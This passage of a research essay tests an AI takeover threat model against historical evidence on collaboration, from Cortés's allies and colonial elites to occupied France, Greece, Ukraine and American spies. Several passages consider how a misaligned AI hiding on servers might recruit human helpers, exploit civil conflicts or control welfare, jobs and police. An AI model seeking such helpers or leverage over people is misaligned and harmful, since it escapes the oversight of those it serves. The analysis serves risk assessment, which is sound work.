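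There are still grounds for keeping the caveat. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo himself says that, of the three conquests, only Afonso's was not helped by plague or civil war, but Afonso had more support from home and wanted ports rather than whole empires. Disease was spreading in both cases where a tiny force brought down an entire empire.

Disorder can also help an outsider even when no one is alienated. In a war of succession, both sides may accept the monarchy's authority and disagree only about who should rule, and either might welcome armed help from a foreigner.

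### What the allies received

Tlaxcala used the Spaniards' weakness to bargain for more. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. More than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans were lost, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. Its kings renewed the alliance, but their new demands included lordship over Cholula and two other cities. According to Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions*, the basic terms were that Tlaxcala would keep a separate identity, swear allegiance to the Spanish king and accept Catholicism. The Spaniards also promised privileges that other native peoples would not have, such as keeping their own names.

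Tlaxcala, one of the Spaniards' allies, successfully argued for semi-autonomy as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* traces the Tlaxcalans' expectation of a higher status to the alliance. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region in violation of the treaties, but Tlaxcala did better than this suggests.

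The Tlaxcalans had to keep pressing that claim. Their historian Diego Muñoz Camargo sailed to Spain to present the king with a history that portrayed them as loyal from the start. It pictures local people giving Cortés turkeys at the first meeting, but a map by the neighbouring Otomi shows Spanish horsemen beheading people in the same encounter.

Cortés hanged Xicotencatl the Younger in 1521, officially for deserting. Hassig doubts the charge because the Spaniards did not punish other allies for leaving. He thinks Cortés wanted to remove a potential opponent. Tlaxcala's other leaders accepted the official explanation.

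Carballo thinks the allies misjudged what a Spanish victory would bring because they expected an empire like those they knew, which took tribute and left local politics and religion alone. Spain was starting to impose much more direct rule. The Tlaxcalans were convinced helpers, since they knew whom they were fighting for and wanted that side to win, but they misunderstood what winning would mean. People who sided with an AI could make a similar mistake if they assumed it would behave like the human rulers they had known.

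### Bargains with local elites

Conquest took a few years in Mexico, but European empires then had to govern for generations with very few Europeans. In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed that they did so by collaborating with local elites. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues explain that in Robinson's theory this collaboration helped create, sustain and eventually end empires. They prefer the word "cooperation" for most of these relationships, partly because French and German readers associate "collaboration" with the Nazi occupation.

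British India is the obvious example. According to Open Magazine's *The Un-Indian Civil Service*, only 4,000 of the 168,000 Britons living there in 1931 worked in civil government, or about one for every 75,000 of the country's nearly 300 million people. The ratio was less extreme in French West Africa in the late 1930s, where African chiefs made up for the shortage of French administrators. According to the textbook *Ways of the World with Sources*, the region had 385 French administrators and more than 50,000 chiefs for about 15 million people, or some 130 chiefs to each administrator.

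In the late eighteenth century, the Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a formally independent state in southern India, agreed to cooperate with the British if they supplied troops he could use against his Indian enemies. Like the Tlaxcalan council, he wanted outside military help for a conflict of his own. British diplomats at his court had to follow its customs to get a hearing.

Robinson's critics say he concentrated too much on elites and drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised. Coercion is a more serious problem for his account. Bührer and colleagues point out that when cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it with violence, and that officials often obtained declarations of consent by force. *Bureaucracy, Power and Violence in Colonial India* (Heath, 2016) describes the benign Raj that governed through local elites rather than coercion as a myth that former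 colonial officials and other writers helped to spread. In 1931, 60,000 Britons in India served in the army and police, fifteen times as many as in civil government. The small number of British officials shows that the Raj depended on Indians to do its work, but not that they did it willingly or because their previous rulers had disappointed them.

### Rival states and alienated citizens

Most of these allies don't fit the threat model. The Tlaxcalans were not alienated from the Aztec state, because they had never belonged to it, and their own state worked well enough for its council to end one war and start another. The later view of them as traitors assumes a shared Indian cause, which Hassig argues did not exist at the time. A closer modern parallel would be a government or armed faction that sided with an AI against a rival, a possibility Carl Shulman raised in his 2023 interview. High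 legitimacy would make such a partner more useful to the AI, since the partner's soldiers would follow it into the alliance.

The subject cities that defected are somewhat closer to the alienated citizens of a modern state, but they had their own warriors and canoes, and rulers who could commit a whole city at once. Ordinary people did not always agree. When Cortés destroyed statues of the gods in Cempoala, the commoners revolted against the alliance their leaders had made. Alienated citizens usually have no army to bring, so an AI would have to win them over one at a time.

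A few people in these histories gave important help individually. Malintzin, a Nahuatl speaker who translated for Cortés and made his alliances possible, was one of twenty enslaved women given to the Spaniards after an early battle. She had so little choice that her case is poor evidence of willingness to collaborate.

Ghulam Husain Khan is probably the nearest match. His family had served the Mughal empire and the rulers of Bengal, and in the 1770s, with Mughal power in decline, he offered his services to the British. But he described how misgovernment and corruption by East India Company officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and he did not expect the British ever to understand Indian principles of government. The historian Christopher Bayly called officials like him "uneasy collaborators". They seem to have joined the British mainly to protect or advance their careers, so a failing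 state could lose skilled officials to an outsider simply because it no longer offered them good prospects.

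## Collaboration under military occupation

Unlike the Tlaxcalans, most people who collaborate with a military occupier can offer only their labour, local knowledge or official position. They belong to a state that has just failed to protect them. If institutional failure produces collaborators, occupied countries should have many of them.

The word "collaboration" got its bad name in France. Marshal Philippe Pétain led the authoritarian government at Vichy that replaced the French Republic after its defeat in the summer of 1940. He met Hitler that October and six days later announced on the radio that the two countries envisaged "a collaboration" (Brook, 2008, *Collaboration in the History of Wartime East Asia*). He claimed the arrangement would spare France something worse.

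Hoffmann (1968), in *Collaborationism in France during World War II*, distinguished collaboration for reasons of state from collaborationism. Officials who collaborated for reasons of state dealt with Germany as a beaten government deals with the victor. Some did so reluctantly because they saw no alternative, while others saw the defeat as an opportunity, for example to get rid of parliamentary democracy. Collaborationists wanted to work with the Nazis, either for their own benefit or because they hoped Germany would help them remake France.

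Jacques Doriot, a former Communist leader who founded the fascist French Popular Party (PPF) and fought on the Eastern Front in German uniform, belonged to the ideological group. He was a convinced helper and was certainly alienated from the Republic. Collaborationists who worked for money or position were paid helpers. A reluctant Vichy official is harder to place, since he knew whom he was helping and took no bribe, but didn't particularly want Germany to win. A government that gave an AI system more computing power in the hope of better treatment would have a similar motive.

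Many people in the Vichy regime despised the Republic but loved France. The political scientists Matthew Kocher, Adria Lawrence and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2018 that nationalism cannot explain why some French people resisted and others collaborated, because there were nationalists on both sides. In their account, right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win and used collaboration to suppress the French left, which they blamed for the defeat. People like that might help an AI if they thought it would save their country or defeat their domestic opponents, but they probably wouldn't do so out of indifference to the nation.

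### Getting by under occupation

Few people under occupation were ministers or fascists. The historian Philippe Burrin, in *France under the Germans* (published in French in 1995), preferred the word "accommodation" for what the rest did. The most basic form was keeping the trains and public offices running, which the French needed but which also helped the Germans. Some people went further than they had to. For instance, companies sought German orders and professionals cultivated German contacts. Accommodation could also become political, where it overlapped with what Hoffmann described. Most accommodation came from necessity or self-interest, neither of which requires a prior grievance against one's own state.

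Brook found much the same in China. In late 1937 the Japanese army advanced from Shanghai to Nanjing with extreme violence against civilians. In France collaboration began with the national government, but in the Yangtze Delta it began in the county towns, where local elites came forward to make agreements with the army's agents. Most of their work was then the mundane business of supplying food, organising transport and arranging security, which local leaders have to do under any government.

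Chinese historians have often attributed collaboration to the collaborators' earlier connections with Japan. Brook thinks this explanation has too many exceptions. The head of Nanjing's government under the occupation had a law degree from Tokyo, but Ma Chaojun, the mayor in 1937, had also studied in Japan, where he trained in aviation, and he fled west with the Chinese government. Most of the county elites who worked with the Japanese had never been to Japan.

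In January 1939 a residents' association in Shanghai wrote to the city's collaborationist government about a local administrative matter. The letter praised Japan's advanced culture and the sincerity of its people, and called the Japanese good neighbours and guides. Brook sees no need to assume that the residents believed this, since flattering the occupier was how people got things done. If an AI controlled something people needed, their public praise for it would be equally poor evidence that they meant it.

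Brook argues that "occupation creates collaboration". The invasion closed the usual routes to office and influence, and the occupiers opened new ones. A few people sided with the Japanese early, when nobody knew how far the army would advance or whether it would stay. Many more came to terms with the occupiers from the spring of 1938, once the Japanese position looked stable. Those who backed Japan's claims mostly wanted to remove Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government. They regarded the arrangement as temporary and expected full Chinese sovereignty under their own control to follow. Brook finds little evidence that more than a few of them took Japan's war aims seriously.

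Hostility to the Nationalists is the closest thing to alienation in this account, and it made some people useful to Japan but not loyal to it. Brook quotes the historians Michael Marrus and Robert Paxton as writing that occupiers find their accomplices among "disaffected, sympathetic, or ambitious elements" of the conquered population. The threat model covers the disaffected, but in the Yangtze Delta the ambitious seem to have been at least as important, along with many people who needed the food supply to keep functioning.

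### The hero of Verdun

*Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed statistical study of who collaborated, examines whether towns whose soldiers had served under Pétain in the First World War produced more Nazi collaborators in the Second. Its findings suggest that trust, rather than alienation, led people to collaborate.

*Heroes and Villains*, a 2020 working paper by Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, starts from a list that French military intelligence compiled around the end of the occupation. The list has 95,314 names, including members of fascist parties, volunteers for German units, paramilitaries who hunted Jews and resistance fighters, and people who collaborated economically. France had about 41 million inhabitants, so roughly 23 in every 10,000 were on the list.

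The comparison depends on how the French army rotated regiments through the Battle of Verdun in 1916 to give its troops some rest. Pétain commanded there directly from 26 February to 1 May, and other generals commanded until December. The regiments had recruited locally in 1914, so Cagé and colleagues could link each one to its home municipalities. Of the 153 line regiments that went to Verdun, 92 served under Pétain. The timing of the rotation determined which ones did, not the politics of their home towns. The two groups of towns had voted similarly in 1914, and they lost similar proportions of their men in the war.

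The main analysis estimates an equation of this form across about 35,000 municipalities:

$$y_i = \beta P_i + \gamma V_i + \delta' X_i + \mu_{d(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the logarithm of listed collaborators per inhabitant in municipality $i$. $P_i$ indicates whether the municipality's regiment served under Pétain at Verdun, and $V_i$ whether it served at Verdun at all. $X_i$ contains the municipality's 1911 population and 1914 vote shares, $\mu_{d(i)}$ accounts for factors shared across its department (a French administrative district), and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.07, so municipalities whose regiments served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7 percent more collaborators per head. The standard error is about 0.025, so the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 12 percent.

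The online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* reports several checks. Comparing municipalities close to the borders between regiments' recruiting areas gives an effect of about 10 percent. Using different sources of names, from American wartime intelligence and from records of French volunteers who fought for Germany in the east, gives about 6 percent.

Cagé and colleagues suggest that Verdun gave Pétain and the men who served under him a shared credential as heroes. Because a hero has already shown that he will sacrifice himself for the nation, people are more likely to believe he has its interests at heart when he recommends something repugnant. The veterans then spread Pétain's views in their home towns, influencing people who hadn't fought. A veteran who later turned against Pétain would also have cast doubt on his own claim to heroism, which might explain why these towns still supplied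 volunteers in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was clearly losing.

The pattern across regiments fits this explanation fairly well. There was no significant effect from serving under Pétain before or after Verdun, serving at Verdun just after his promotion, or serving under Ferdinand Foch, the other hero-marshal, who died in 1929. Towns linked to Pétain at Verdun had also moved to the political right long before the occupation. In 1936, Pétain gave a front-page interview two days before the second round of a parliamentary election, and these towns swung 7 percentage points from left to right between the rounds.

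French historians criticized the data while the study was still a working paper. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) describes the dispute in a blog post also called *Heroes and villains*. By 1916 the army had mixed its regiments so thoroughly that their local links were weak. The critics looked at infantrymen of the 1914 intake from the Châteauroux recruiting office who had died by the end of 1916. Only 10 percent were in the local regiment when they died. The critics also distrusted the list because it attributes 9,403 names to the PPF, which had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members, and because nobody knows exactly who compiled it.

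The economists replied that mixing the regiments would make them underestimate the effect. Gelman agrees that this should be true on average if the errors are random, but notes that noise or other regional differences can more easily swamp a weaker signal. He also worries that the towns may have differed in how likely collaborators were to be listed, rather than in how many collaborators they had. The alternative sources of names partly address this concern, but not the one about mixing. The effect is probably real but small, and its exact size is very uncertain.

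Even the full 7 percent would explain few individual cases. If towns linked to Pétain held 57 percent of the population, which is their share of municipalities, the attributable share formula from earlier, applied to this link instead of to alienation, gives

$$\frac{0.57 \times 0.07}{1 + 0.57 \times 0.07} \approx 4\%$$

or about 3,700 of the names on the list. The calculation leaves out whatever influence Pétain had on every town alike, which could have been much larger. La Vie des idées (2011) describes the mass support for Pétain in 1940 as partly an illusion. It rested on gratitude to the man who had stopped the invasion and on confidence in the hero of Verdun.

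People who had lost faith in the Republic may have been more willing to trust Pétain. In an early version of the alienation argument, Franck wrote in 1942 that a "deep abyss" between the French and their government was probably the most important cause of the defeat. A comparison of French towns cannot test this argument, because the Republic had failed all of them. But the comparison does suggest that collaboration was more common where people had a particular reason to trust Pétain, who recommended it.

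Pétain's case complicates the threat model, which treats legitimacy as protection, because he had enough legitimacy to make collaboration look patriotic. An AI that won over a widely admired general or president might gain more help from loyal citizens than it could get from alienated ones, and the loyal citizens would think they were serving their country.

### Control and revenge in Greece

In France a single government told people to collaborate, but in Greece several armed groups competed for people's obedience. Germany, Italy and Bulgaria occupied the country in 1941, and the resistance soon split. The largest movement was the communist-led National Liberation Front (EAM), whose guerrilla army, ELAS, fought the occupiers, rival resistance groups and Greek collaborators.

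In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas used evidence from Greece to argue that collaboration, meaning help for either side, depends more on who controls a place than on what its people believed beforehand. An armed group in firm control of a village can protect people who help it and punish those who help its enemies. This gives villagers who would rather stay out of the war good reason to cooperate, and the other side's sympathisers good reason to keep quiet. Lasting control can also change people's loyalties.

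Kalyvas rated control in the villages of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, on a five-point scale. In zone 1, occupation forces and officials moved freely day and night, and the guerrillas had no organisation. In zone 3, a garrison held the village, but its soldiers did not move freely after dark, officials usually slept elsewhere, and guerrillas visited every night. In zone 5, the guerrillas were in full control.

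In 2008 Kalyvas applied the argument to the Security Battalions, the Greek units that fought the guerrillas on Germany's behalf. He found that villages supplied more recruits where the Germans were in control and where the guerrillas had previously used violence against local people. He argues that this violence depended mainly on how much territory the guerrillas controlled, which was largely a matter of geography, rather than on which villages they already expected to collaborate. He also argues that German control was unrelated to the villagers' political preferences.

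The dates of Greece's Security Battalions are evidence against the idea that collaborators simply back the likely winner, as some of the Aztecs' subjects did. The Greek government authorised the first battalions in April 1943, after the German defeat at Stalingrad. According to the encyclopedia article *Security Battalions*, they grew only after Italy's surrender that September, when ELAS seized Italian weapons. Several units formed in 1944, when Germany was retreating on every front. That October, the *Daily Express* ran the headline "In Greece, 'Quislings' are pro-British". Many of these men seem to have been fighting their Greek enemies with German help. According to Close's *Schism in Greek society under Axis occupation*, the leaders of EAM admitted that they hated the collaborationist troops more than the Germans.

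Several scholars think Kalyvas understates the role of politics. The far right and Nazi sympathisers were the main backers of the battalions' creation, so prior beliefs clearly mattered at the top, even if local control and revenge explain more of the ordinary recruits. Greek critics objected that an emphasis on guerrilla violence makes collaborators look like victims and neglects what the occupiers did. Laia Balcells found that in the Spanish Civil War, violence behind the front lines depended partly on pre-war political rivalries, which limits how widely Kalyvas's argument applies. *The Greek Historiography of the 1940s. A Reassessment* describes how EAM mobilised large parts of Greek society, including women and young people previously excluded from politics. An explanation based mainly on control does not easily explain why people joined EAM before it controlled any territory.

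Many recruits wanted revenge for grievances that arose during the occupation, which a 1939 survey of trust in the Greek state would have missed. An AI that could exploit a violent conflict between citizens might similarly find helpers who had no complaint about their institutions until the fighting began.

### Famine, terror and German rule

Occupied Soviet territory should be the easiest place to find alienated citizens helping an invader. Germany attacked in June 1941. Eight years earlier, a famine caused by Soviet policy had killed more than three million people in Ukraine. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police had shot nearly 700,000 people across the Soviet Union. In the western regions annexed in 1939 and 1940, Soviet authorities were still deporting people in the weeks before the invasion.

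By common estimates, around a million Soviet citizens served in or alongside the German forces. Some drove, cooked and dug for the army as auxiliaries, while others were soldiers in national legions, concentration camp guards or local policemen. The auxiliary police alone grew to perhaps 300,000 men in 1942, and some of them took part in the murder of their Jewish neighbours. Mayors and village elders ran local administration under the occupation.

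Resentment of Soviet rule helped the Germans in Ukraine at first. The historian Karel Berkhoff, in *Harvest of Despair* (2004), describes widespread hope that the Germans would break up the collective farms. They kept most of the farms because collective farming was a convenient way to extract grain. They also starved Kyiv and took huge numbers of people to Germany as forced labourers. Much of the population came to hate them, and people who had welcomed a change of ruler did not stay loyal to one who treated them as badly or worse.

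Hunger and captivity explain much of the rest. German forces captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and some 3.3 million of them died, mostly from starvation, disease and shootings. Recruiters went into the camps looking for auxiliaries and guards. A prisoner who volunteered may have hated Stalin, but he also had a good chance of dying if he stayed. His decision is therefore almost no evidence of his politics, and counting such prisoners as alienated citizens would greatly overstate the share of collaboration attributable to failing institutions.

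Men outside the camps had somewhat more choice. Martin Dean's *Collaboration in the Holocaust* (2000), a study of local police in Belarus and Ukraine, finds a mixture of antisemitism, anti-communism, ambition and greed among the early volunteers. Police service also brought pay, rations and protection from forced labour in Germany. The Germans later conscripted men, and some policemen deserted to the partisans as the Red Army approached.

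A stricter test compares places that suffered more under Soviet rule with places that suffered less. Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov did this for the Ukrainian famine in a 2019 article that covered eight decades of local political behaviour. The communities that had suffered most from the famine behaved more loyally than others when Moscow could credibly threaten retribution, but showed more opposition when the threat receded. Similarly, soldiers from heavily repressed areas were not especially likely to flee while they were under Red Army control.

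If this is right, alienation can stay hidden for years and then matter a great deal once a state can no longer punish. It would be dangerous to assume that few people in a quiet population would help an outsider. But the finding also partly supports Kalyvas, because the same grievance led to opposite behaviour depending on who was in control.

In a 2011 study, Diana Dumitru and Carter Johnson compared how civilians treated Jews in two neighbouring regions under Romanian occupation. Between the wars, Bessarabia had belonged to Romania, while Transnistria had been Soviet and had gone through famine and terror. Yet civilians in Transnistria were less likely to attack Jews and more likely to help them. Dumitru and Johnson attribute this to two decades of Soviet policy against antisemitism. Persecuting Jews was only one form of collaboration, but by this measure the population with more reason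 to hate its old government helped the occupiers less.

### Ukraine since 2022

Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia seems to have assumed, much as the threat model does, that failing institutions produce collaborators. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2022 that Russia's security service had obtained surveys showing that Ukrainians were pessimistic and distrusted politicians and most institutions. Russian planners expected little resistance and plenty of local cooperation.

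In December 2021, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that only 27 percent of Ukrainians trusted their president. A year later, 84 percent did. The Russian invaders found collaborators, but nowhere near the general acquiescence they needed. The prewar surveys were probably accurate, but low political trust was a poor guide to what people would do when a foreign army arrived, perhaps because many who distrusted their politicians had never doubted that the country was theirs.

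The people who took the top jobs under Russian occupation often had earlier political ties. Volodymyr Saldo, whom Russia installed as head of the Kherson region, was a former mayor of Kherson and had sat in Ukraine's parliament for the Party of Regions, which favoured closer relations with Russia. Yevhen Balytskyi, his counterpart in the Zaporizhzhia region, had a similar background and had also held office in Ukraine.

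Ukraine made collaboration a separate crime in March 2022. The offence, article 111-1 of the criminal code, ranges from publicly denying Russian aggression to serving in the occupation's courts or police. The sentences vary accordingly:

- a former employee of the occupation police received 12 years in prison and lost his property, according to Regionews.UA's *Collaborator from Zaporizhzhia sentenced to 12 years*;
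- two former Ukrainian judges who went to work for the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk received 12 years in their absence, as Cherlensky (2026) reports in *Tortured and convicted a civilian in a fabricated case*;
- a woman who organised a sham referendum in the Kherson region received eight years, also in her absence, according to Shevchenko (2026), in *Organised a pseudo-referendum in the Kherson region*.

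Ukrainian prosecutors had opened several thousand collaboration cases by the end of 2023. *More than 2,500 traitors and collaborators are wanted in Ukraine* (Chyrenko, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Ukraine was looking for 2,664 of its citizens under three articles on crimes against national security. These figures don't measure how common collaboration is, because they depend on which territory Ukraine has recovered, what evidence survived and how broadly the law defines the crime. Millions of people have lived under Russian occupation at some point since 2022, and the authorities cannot investigate most of what happens in places they don't control.

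Court records are also a weak source on motive. Defendants tried in absentia give no account of themselves, and those who are present have every reason to claim duress. Prosecutors mainly have to prove what a defendant did and that she did it voluntarily, not whether she acted out of sympathy with Russia, ambition, or the need for a wage. So these cases are good evidence of the kinds of work an occupier needs, but little evidence of how many collaborators were alienated from Ukraine beforehand.

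The legal dispute centres on the meaning of "voluntarily". Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that the law is too vague and that courts have punished people whose work mainly kept civilians alive. Tetiana Potapenko, a neighbourhood volunteer in Lyman, went to prison for five years after acting as a go-between with the occupation authorities. She said she had been helping residents get supplies, while prosecutors said she had willingly taken an official role. Burrin would probably have called much of this accommodation, but courts have to decide whether it was criminal.

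The courts have moved a little towards the critics. Sudovo-Yurydychna Hazeta's *The Supreme Court shapes practice during the war* (2026) reports that rulings from April required closer checks on whether accused collaborators had acted voluntarily. A narrower definition of collaboration would reduce convictions without changing how anyone behaved. Any count of an AI's collaborators would also depend on the definition used. If it included everyone who did useful work for the AI, it would mostly measure how many people had needed the work.

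### Food, jobs and force

An occupier can make refusal very dangerous. The Insider's *At least 555 Ukrainians have faced treason and espionage charges from Russia* (2026) covers cases since the full-scale invasion began. Myrnyi's *Two women in occupied Ukraine get 14-year terms for alleged treason* (2026) describes a recent case from the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region, where the women were sentenced for allegedly gathering information on Russian troops by watching them and questioning residents. People who know about such sentences may keep quiet or cooperate even if they detest the occupier.

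Occupiers usually also control ordinary necessities, so someone who wants a ration card, a teaching job or permission to travel has to deal with them. This is why so many more people accommodated occupiers than collaborated out of ideology. A misaligned AI that was still hiding on other people's servers would control none of these things. It could offer money or make threats, but a person who turned it down would still have a job, a food supply and a police force to call.

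The people who might willingly help an AI at that stage are therefore most comparable to the few in the Yangtze Delta who gambled on Japan before anyone knew whether the army would stay. Many more people adapted later, so estimates based on whole occupations would greatly exaggerate how much willing help the AI could expect. But an AI has an advantage over an army because it can conceal who is asking for help.

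An AI could also come to control necessities without an invasion. If a government let one system allocate welfare payments, hire staff and direct the police, people would have to deal with it much as the residents of Shanghai dealt with their Japanese occupiers. They would cooperate whether or not they had trusted the government that put it in charge. The number of alienated citizens would then matter less than whether anyone could still get paid, fed and protected without the AI's approval.

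## Spies, leakers and other insiders

Unlike most people under occupation, a government employee who spies in peacetime could usually refuse without losing her salary or home, so her case is better evidence of how willing people are to collaborate. Her access would also make her hard for a misaligned AI to replace.

### Why 209 Americans did it

The most detailed public studies of American spies come from PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986, shortly after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses 209 people who committed espionage or closely related offences. Courts had convicted most of them. The rest include people who defected, killed themselves or made a deal before trial, where the evidence against them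 was clear.

Coders worked from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. They assigned each person one main motive and, where the evidence suggested it, secondary ones. Herbig calls this a subjective judgement, since nobody interviewed the offenders for the study and spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way once they are caught.

The study groups people by when they began spying, not when the authorities found them. It reports secondary motives as a share of all motives, which makes each one look rarer than it was, so the table converts the counts into shares of people.

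| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money, main motive | 44% | 64% | 37% |
| Money, any part | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties, main motive | 22% | 18% | 36% |
| Divided loyalties, any part | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement, main motive | 18% | 7% | 15% |
| Disgruntlement, any part | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation, any part | 9% | 16% | 33% |

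Disgruntlement was the main motive for only 27 of the 209 people and played some part for 59. It has stayed fairly steady as a motive, while money has become less important since the 1980s and divided loyalties have become more important. Ingratiation, the wish to please someone such as a spouse, friend or handler, grew fastest. That fits the possibility that some people would help an AI out of attachment to it, whatever they thought of their government.

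PERSEREC's list has grown with each report, from 117 people in 1992 to 150 in Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001*, and 173 in 2008. This doesn't mean espionage is becoming more common, because some of the 36 people added since 2008 had started much earlier and were only discovered later. The authorities also began to treat more kinds of conduct as espionage, including leaks to the press, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets. About 95 percent of those who began before 1990 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which mostly means passing defence secrets to a foreign government, compared with 78 percent of those who began later. Herbig thinks this wider definition is one reason for the increase in divided loyalties.

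Of the people who began after 1990, 60 percent volunteered and 68 percent received no payment. These figures make the threat model's fourth link, in which the AI finds its helpers, look easier.

### Angry at the boss or at the state

Herbig defines disgruntlement as a feeling of betrayal, disappointment or resentment about treatment "usually experienced in a job or professional setting". *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), a CIA psychologist's essay on espionage and leaking, gives two examples. William Kampiles, a junior CIA officer, wanted to get back at a supervisor who had not supported his transfer to more exciting work. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, was bitterly angry at the bureau. Someone can hate a supervisor and still think the government is legitimate, so most of the disgruntlement in Herbig's data probably isn't alienation from the state.

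Divided loyalties also differ from alienation. Herbig uses the term for people who put a commitment to another country or cause before the United States. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an army arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph about 150 classified documents between 1979 and 1985. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel "without harming the United States". Kadish seems to have felt loyal to both countries. Ana Montes, a military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, is closer to the threat model because she thought American policy towards the island was cruel and felt morally obliged to resist it. But she objected to one policy, and she already had a cause to serve.

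Herbig has no separate category for ideology and counts a commitment to Communism as a divided loyalty, along with an immigrant's attachment to his country of birth. No category covers people who thought the American government had lost its right to rule. Any such people are counted within two categories that mostly measure other things.

Herbig's data begin just after the 1930s and 1940s, so they miss what is probably the best American example of failing institutions producing helpers who acted out of conviction. In *Venona* (1999), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence, mainly in those decades. Many were Communists who had joined the party during the Depression or because it opposed fascism. They had a rival system to believe in, however, and a misaligned AI might have nothing comparable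 to offer.

American cases may also understate the role of alienation in states with less legitimacy. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, gave the CIA military secrets from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. Stalin's police had executed his wife's mother and sent her father to a labour camp, and he told the CIA that the dissidents Andrei Sakharov and Alexander Solzhenitsyn had influenced him. He also asked for money, but he was fully alienated from the Soviet state, and he kept his job and access for years while working against it.

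### How rare it is

About 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2015, the year Herbig's data end, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The 67 people in Herbig's most recent group began spying at various times over a 26-year period, or about 2.6 a year. That is roughly 0.6 per million clearance holders a year, or one in 55,000 holders over a thirty-year career.

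This estimate is rough, because some of the 67 had no clearance, which makes the figure too high, and because it leaves out spies who were never caught. If there were ten spies for each one known, the career figure would be about one in 5,500. The denominator is also uncertain. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, puts the number of people eligible for classified access or sensitive posts at 5.4 million in October 2022. But GAO also found that more than 60 percent of the official clearance statistics it checked were wrong or incomplete. Even with these uncertainties, known espionage is extremely rare.

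Spying is rarer still in the general population. Research from the Cato Institute estimates that about one in 13.1 million native-born Americans a year was identified as a spy between 1990 and 2019, even counting commercial spying. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but clearance holders seem to spy several times as often as everyone else despite being vetted, probably because they have secrets to give away.

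The timing of espionage cases fits the threat model poorly. An average of 7.4 people a year began spying in the 1980s, almost three times the later rate. Yet Americans' trust in the federal government partly recovered during that decade, and by 2015 it was close to its lowest recorded level. If distrust were the main cause of espionage, more people should have begun spying in the later period. Soviet money and an influx of young servicemen who tried to sell secrets explain the 1980s better. Some recent spies may not have been caught yet, but there would have to be a great many of them to reverse the pattern.

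A more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. Let $s$ be the share of offenders who were disgruntled and $a$ the share of all clearance holders who were. If disgruntlement caused the whole difference in their behaviour, the attributable share formula from earlier simplifies to

$$\text{attributable share} = 1 - \frac{1-s}{1-a}$$

In Herbig's data, the share of offenders who were disgruntled, $s$, is about 0.28. If 10 percent of clearance holders were equally disgruntled, 20 percent of the offenders would not have spied without their grievance. If 25 percent were, the figure falls to 4 percent, and at 28 percent it is zero. Herbig has no figure for $a$, the share of clearance holders who were disgruntled, and $s$ may be too low because public sources often say little about obscure offenders. The same calculation can't be done for alienation from the state, because nobody has either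 number.

Because spies are so rare, it is also impractical to find them by looking for alienated people. If 20 percent of the 1.36 million Americans with Top Secret clearances in 2015 were alienated, a perfect test for alienation would have flagged 272,000 people. At most a handful of them would have started spying that year.

### From grievance to act

Most people with a grievance never act on it, so something else has to happen first. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four elements that tend to build up in roughly this order:

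1. A person has some predisposition, such as a drinking problem, poor social skills or a history of breaking rules.
2. Personal, professional or financial stress makes it worse.
3. He begins to behave in ways that worry the people around him.
4. His organisation ignores the signs or handles them badly.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying in the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after he had lost his mother. Stress at work is common too. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92 percent of insiders had been through at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. But a bad experience could be a poor performance review, a stressful office or trouble with colleagues. Most people who have held a job for a few years could say the same, so without a comparison group the figure is weak evidence that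 such experiences lead to spying.

The fourth element is the most useful for testing the effect of institutions. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he attacked its computers, and said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. In one study of critical infrastructure, people who had already been dismissed committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage incidents. An employer can apparently make a troubled employee dangerous by treating him badly. This is a kind of institutional failure, but it occurs within a single workplace and can happen even in a country where people trust the government.

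Wilder attributes spying to three conditions: a flawed personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was caught spying for Moscow, the agency asked 1,790 randomly chosen employees what leads people to espionage. Their top answers were emotional problems connected with ambition, anger, lack of recognition and loneliness. Wilder calls "loneliness and its close cousin, alienation" the psychological malady of the digital age, meaning alienation from other people rather than from institutions.

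A spy delivers secrets to a foreign power through a handler who keeps him calm and hidden, while a leaker makes secrets public, usually for no money and, in Wilder's view, often for attention. Wilder distinguishes both from whistleblowers, who raise their concerns through lawful channels.

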